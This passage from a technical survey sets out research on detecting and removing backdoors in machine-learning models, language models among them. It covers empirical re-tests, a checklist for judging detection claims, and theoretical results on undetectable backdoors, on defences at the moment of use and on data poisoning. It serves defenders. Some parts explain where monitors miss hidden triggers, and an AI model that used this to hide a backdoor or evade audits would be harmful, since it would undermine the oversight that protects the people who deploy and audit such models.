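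The re-tests may be too harsh. Abad and colleagues used each method's default settings, which they acknowledge probably understated what several of the methods could do. A company with time to tune a defence might get better results, but it would need a way to tell whether the tuning had worked against an unknown backdoor. The results also depend partly on chance, since attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences when the researchers repeated one experiment ten times.

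All these re-tests used image classifiers, so the failure rates do not apply directly to language models. For example, some image defences look for a trigger for each class, and a model that writes text has no comparable list of classes. *Pando*, *AuditBench*, *ToxScreen* and the sandbagging game all tested language models. TrojAI covered both image and language models, and according to its final report, moving a detector from one domain to another took substantial work. The more general warning about scale seems to apply to language models too. Lelle's weight test was perfect on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and poor on one with 7 billion.

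### A checklist for detection claims

These questions cover the most common ways in which a published result can mislead a defender:

1. **What did the method need?** Count clean examples, reference models, known poisoned models and knowledge of the target behaviour, as well as access to the suspect model. A defender who lacks any of these cannot expect the published result.
2. **What did the extra access add?** Look for a comparison on the same models, with the same time and queries, in which investigators used outputs alone. The output test should be a good one.
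3. **Was the behaviour really hidden?** A method that finds a habit visible in half of all answers may not find one that appears only after a rare trigger.
4. **Did the researchers supply part of the answer?** A list of candidates that includes the real trigger tests the ranking of candidates but not the search for them.
5. **How many clean models did they test?** These should come from varied training recipes and play no part in setting the threshold. Zero false alarms on a dozen or so models is weak evidence.
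6. **How different were the test backdoors from those used to develop the method?** The test should include new triggers, unreliable backdoors and models as large as the defender's own.
7. **Did the attacker know about the defence?** If so, check that the attacker made a serious attempt to evade it and that the resulting backdoor still worked.
8. **Can the defender afford to use it?** The paper should report running time, the effect on a clean model and how much results vary between runs.

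## What theory says about detection and removal

Experiments show how a defence performs against the backdoors researchers have built. A theorem can cover every backdoor of a given kind, including ones nobody has thought of, but only if its assumptions hold.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved the best-known theorem on detection in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient output test can find certain backdoors, and for some classes of model, inspecting the weights does not help either. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends this kind of result to some deep networks.

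These worst-case results show that a skilled attacker could build such a backdoor, but not that ordinary poisoning produces one. According to *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026), practical defences exploit structure that worst-case constructions lack, such as the clustering of triggered inputs in a model's activations.

The 2022 result also concerns judging a model before anyone has supplied the trigger. Theoretical results are more encouraging for defenders who instead examine each input as it arrives, or who correct the model's answers without deciding whether the model has a backdoor.

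### A game with a random trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes detection at the moment of use as a game. The game is defined for a class of functions that answer yes or no, and the trigger is one complete input instead of a phrase or patch.

1. The attacker chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an original function f from the class.
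2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but may disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description and must work out which pair it is.

The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detection method succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ (guessing achieves 1/2) against every attacker, including one who knows the method.

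The order of the first two steps matters. Suppose every function in the class answers yes to exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an original function that answers yes to it, then a backdoored function that answers yes to some other random input. Whichever way the coin landed, the defender would receive a function that answers yes to one random input, along with a second, unrelated input. The defender couldn't distinguish the two cases and could only guess.

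Requiring a random trigger prevents this, but it is the least realistic rule of the game, because someone who poisons training data can choose a trigger that suits the attack. The guarantees below don't cover that attacker.

### VC dimension and the statistical theorem

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

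One class of rules approves a loan if the applicant's credit score is at or above some cutoff. A cutoff of 550 approves a score of 600, and a cutoff of 650 rejects it, so both labels are possible. But no cutoff approves a score of 600 and rejects a score of 700, so the VC dimension is 1. Rules with both a lower and an upper limit have a VC dimension of 2, because they can label any two scores in all four ways but cannot approve the lowest and highest of three scores while rejecting the middle one.

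A low VC dimension limits how selectively an attacker can change a model's answers. Suppose a model approves scores of 500 or more, scores from 0 to 999 are equally likely, and the random trigger is 300. To approve a score of 300, the attacker has to lower the cutoff to 300 or less, which changes the answer for at least 200 scores, or 20% of inputs. If ε is 0.1%, the attacker can change the answer for only one score, which works only if the trigger is 499 or 500.

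The class of all possible rules for these 1,000 scores is at the other extreme, with a VC dimension of 1,000. With this class, the attacker can flip any single answer, and a defender who doesn't know the right answers can't detect the change.

For a class with VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can achieve a confidence of about

1 − c × d × ε

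where c is a constant, or one half if that is larger. The defender therefore wins reliably if ε is far below 1/d. The proof uses this method:

1. Record the suspect function's answers on about 1/(5ε) random inputs.
2. From those answers alone, predict the answer to the input under test.
3. Repeat with fresh random inputs many times and take a majority vote.
4. Flag the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect function's own answer.

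With ε = 0.1%, each round uses 200 inputs, with at most a 20% chance that any of them is altered. Most predictions therefore reflect only the original behaviour. For the loan rules, the proof guarantees that the defender wins about 98.5% of the time, given enough rounds.

Rarity, which defeats random output tests, helps the defender here, because a rare alteration is unlikely to contaminate the samples.

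The numbers are much less favourable for language models. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's plain-language account of its own work, puts the VC dimension of a neural network close to its number of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the guarantee would therefore hold only if ε were well below one in 7 billion. A trigger that turns up in one ordinary input in a million is too common to be covered. A string of five random tokens could be rare enough, but to keep the failure rate near 3%, the proof would need about 700 billion samples per round and an exponential-time algorithm.

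ARC points out that networks often learn from far fewer examples than VC theory suggests, and that this would also help a defence based on learning. The theorem is best read as support for a general approach. Activation-matched fine-tuning follows similar logic. Voting among several reference models would be a natural addition to it, because one of them might be trained on a prompt that contains the trigger, but most would not.

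Christiano and colleagues prove almost the same guarantee for a defender who samples random functions close to the suspect function and compares their answers with the suspect function's. Functional attribution is similar but compares losses instead of answers. Neither theorem covers these practical methods directly, so experiments are still needed to measure their error rates.

### Defenders with limited time

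A defence is efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in the input's length and 1/δ. A class is efficiently learnable if an algorithm can, within a similar time bound, closely approximate any function in the class from random labelled examples. The defender can use this algorithm to make the predictions in the voting method, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, provided that ε is small enough.

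Some classes of functions can be defended against backdoors even though they can't be learned efficiently, partly because a learner has to reproduce the whole function while a defender has to judge only one input. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a large collection of random functions, any two of which disagree on about half of all inputs. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions from examples, but defending them is trivial because the attacker cannot find two that differ on only a few inputs.

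Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input's bits until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf after k tests receives 1/2ᵏ of them.

Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth j in the original tree and a leaf at depth k in the backdoored one. Every input that reaches both leaves gets the wrong answer, and these make up at least 1/2^(j+k) of all inputs. If ε is 1/2⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, then j + k must be at least 40, so at least one of the leaves is at depth 20 or more. In an original tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf that deep at most 1,000/2²⁰ of the time, or about 0.1%. The defender can therefore flag every input that reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more and be wrong at most about 0.1% of the time.

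This check takes one run of the tree and no other examples. It can't be done from outputs alone, because the answer does not reveal the depth of the leaf. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic" because it uses the way the function reached its answer. This example is the clearest theoretical argument for internal access in this literature, but it applies only to a kind of model much simpler than a neural network.

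A simple mechanistic check that looks for unusual values at each step can miss a backdoor even in a small logical formula. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor on a single input, where every pattern of values that an individual step can receive is also common on random inputs. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the rare condition that triggers the backdoor. Monitors that look for unusual activations one at a time could miss backdoors for the same reason, and nobody has a comparable method for rewriting a large neural network.

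Christiano and colleagues prove that, under cryptographic assumptions, the class of all reasonably small logic circuits is not efficiently defendable, meaning that an efficient defender with the full circuit and the triggered input can do only negligibly better than guessing. Since neural networks are about as expressive as circuits, no efficient detector can protect every possible network.

This proof depends on the attacker keeping a secret used to build the function. A defender who had that secret could easily detect the trigger, so ARC suggests that information about how a model was trained might make detection feasible even in the worst case. This gives buyers a reason to ask for training records as well as weights. It is still unknown whether shallow circuits, which are easier to analyse, are efficiently defendable.

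### Correcting answers without looking for a backdoor

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense that doesn't require detecting the backdoor. The defender never trusts the model's answer to an input that an attacker may have chosen, and instead works out the answer from the model's responses to other inputs. Computer scientists have used the same idea since the 1980s to correct programs that are right on most but not all inputs.

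Suppose a model should predict a delivery cost of 2 + 3x dollars for a distance x between 0 and 10 kilometres. The right answer for 4 kilometres is $14, but a backdoor makes the model answer $0 there and at a few other distances. The defender picks two random points x and x′ on the same side of 4, at distances r and r′ from it, and extends the straight line through the model's two answers:

estimate = (r′ × f(x) − r × f(x′)) / (r′ − r)

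For x = 6 and x′ = 9, the model answers 20 and 29. The distances are 2 and 5, so the estimate is (5 × 20 − 2 × 29)/3 = 14. The defender repeats this with new points:

| Points | Model's answers | Estimate for 4 km |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 9 | 20 and 29 | 14 |
| 5 and 8 | 17 and 26 | 14 |
| 1 and 3 | 5 and 11 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 8.1 and 11 | 13.9 |
| 7 and 9 | 0 and 29 | −43.5 |

The fourth row includes a small ordinary error, and the last includes another altered answer. The mean of the five estimates is about 2.5, which is useless, but the median is 14. An attacker can shift the mean by any amount with a few bad answers, but can shift the median substantially only by spoiling about half the estimates. The proof assumes that the model is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, so at most 32% of the pairs that the defender keeps can be bad.

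Choosing the points takes more care when inputs have many dimensions. Each point on its own must be uniformly distributed over all possible inputs, because the model is known to be accurate only on typical ones. Picking the second point evenly along the line would put too many points near the input under test, where the attacker may have altered every answer. In a ten-dimensional ball, only 0.1% of the volume lies within half the radius of the centre, but a point picked evenly along a line from the centre would land there half the time. Goldwasser and colleagues correct for this by choosing distant points more often.

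The same argument shows a weakness in a more familiar defence, which averages a model's answers over small random changes to the input. This works if the backdoor leaves most of those answers unchanged, but an attacker can alter the answers for all the inputs near a given one without noticeably reducing overall accuracy. The distortion tests that defenders use to screen speech recordings also stay close to the original input, so their success depends on how wide a range of inputs triggers the backdoor.

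### What the correction requires

The defender needs only query access, but must be able to choose the queries. For linear functions, the number of queries does not grow with the number of inputs n, while learning the function from scratch takes at least on the order of n labelled examples. The method also needs three conditions:

- The right answers must be close to a linear function.
- Ordinary inputs must be spread uniformly over a convex region, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.
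- The model must be very accurate on nearly all of those inputs.

A defender can check the last condition with a modest number of trusted examples. The first two conditions are assumptions about the task, so an attacker who controls only the model cannot make them false.

The basic method needs a very accurate model. To guarantee a final error of at most δ, the model must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on 99% of inputs, where n is the number of input variables. For a cost model with 100 variables and a tolerance of $1, its errors must be below a twentieth of a cent. The requirement is this strict because, with many variables, the two random points tend to lie far from the input under test and at almost equal distances, so r′ − r is small and any error grows. The attacker can still push the answer up or down at will within the $1 tolerance. If the noise in the true data is harmless and the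 defender has some correctly labelled examples, an improved method removes this systematic bias and reduces the growth in error, though not by much.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend the method to polynomials by using more points on each line, but the error then grows much faster. They also show how to rebuild an entire model in some cases. A function of yes-or-no inputs can be written as a weighted sum of simple patterns. Suppose every pattern in the true function has a weight of at least 0.6 in size, and both that function and the suspect model have a mean squared error of at most 0.01 on the real data. Each weight in the suspect then differs from the true one by at most 0.2, so in the suspect, real patterns have weights of at least 0.4 in size and false ones at most 0.2. The defender uses this gap to identify the real patterns, then estimates their weights again from trusted data. Any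 equally accurate suspect would give the same list of patterns, so the attacker's choices have almost no effect on the result. The method works for shallow decision trees, among other functions.

The two theories of defence give the attacker different powers:

| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the task? | The attacker | Nature |
| Who chooses the triggered input? | Chance | The attacker |
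| What can the defender use? | The function's full description | Queries, and sometimes trusted examples |
| What must the defender achieve? | Tell whether this input is the trigger | Give a good answer that hardly depends on the backdoor |

The second set of rules is closer to a real attack, because the attacker chooses the input. But the method depends on a known relationship between the right answers to different inputs, such as linearity, and the right replies to a language model's prompts have no comparable relationship. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that if the true function has no structure, correcting a suspect model takes roughly as many examples as learning the function again. A company might still use the method on a pricing or forecasting model whose outputs it knows to be nearly linear. The practical repair methods for chatbots still have no guarantee.

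Later work gives some support to doing extra computation after an input arrives. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for some tasks with many valid answers, a defender who does extra computation on each query can resist attacks that would defeat any fixed model produced with the same training budget. The theorem concerns misleading inputs rather than backdoors, and the tasks are artificial.

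### Why ordinary poisoning is different

The strongest impossibility results assume an attacker who can do more than poison data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that this assumption matters. If the attacker's rule for which inputs count as triggered affects training only through the labels on the poisoned examples, then training has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many examples, each marked as triggered or not, can run the same training and recover the rule just as accurately. The attacker therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

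Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One rule depended on a single secret position in a list of 16 numbers. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models applied it to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' copies reached 85% to 93%. A second rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Both sides' models stayed at about 50% accuracy, which is chance, even though the attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples. The two sides were also within about two percentage points of each other on three published attacks, which use grammar, writing style and word statistics as triggers.

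The theorem assumes that the defender already has thousands of correctly labeled examples. A defender who has never seen the trigger has none, so the theorem does not make poisoning easy to detect. Logs from a known attack might supply some. Kaneko tried to obtain them with an existing trigger-search method, using triggers that required one or more strings to appear together. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, the method usually did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples.

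The result also doesn't cover attackers who edit weights directly, tamper with the randomness in training or tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key. It therefore doesn't apply to Microsoft's neuron edits, though comparing the model's weights with the originals can still expose them.

### How many queries a search needs

*What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) addresses the separate problem of finding the first working trigger. It counts the queries a defender needs when computing time is unlimited. The defender knows that the suspect model is one of H possible image classifiers, each with a different working trigger. The defender queries the model by applying candidate triggers to an image and seeing which label it returns.

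One construction compares two families of classifiers. Every candidate has the same success rate in both, and each query returns each label equally often across the two families. The label returned by a failed candidate can rule out about half of the main group of suspects in the first family, but may rule out only one in the second. The table shows how many queries guarantee success.

| Possible classifiers | First family | Second family | Either family, if the defender learns only whether the trigger worked |
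|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| 1,536 | 10 | 511 | 1,535 |

Hwang and Seok confirmed the label-based figures for 24 and 48 on trained networks. The results imply that a backdoor's success rate does not determine how hard it is to find, and that wrong answers can be useful. A tester who records only whether the target behaviour appeared may discard the information that would shorten the search most.

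A real defender has no list of 1,536 possible models and often doesn't know the target behaviour, so these numbers can't be used as a query budget for auditing a language model. They also don't show how to interpret the wrong answers when the output is free text instead of one of a few labels.
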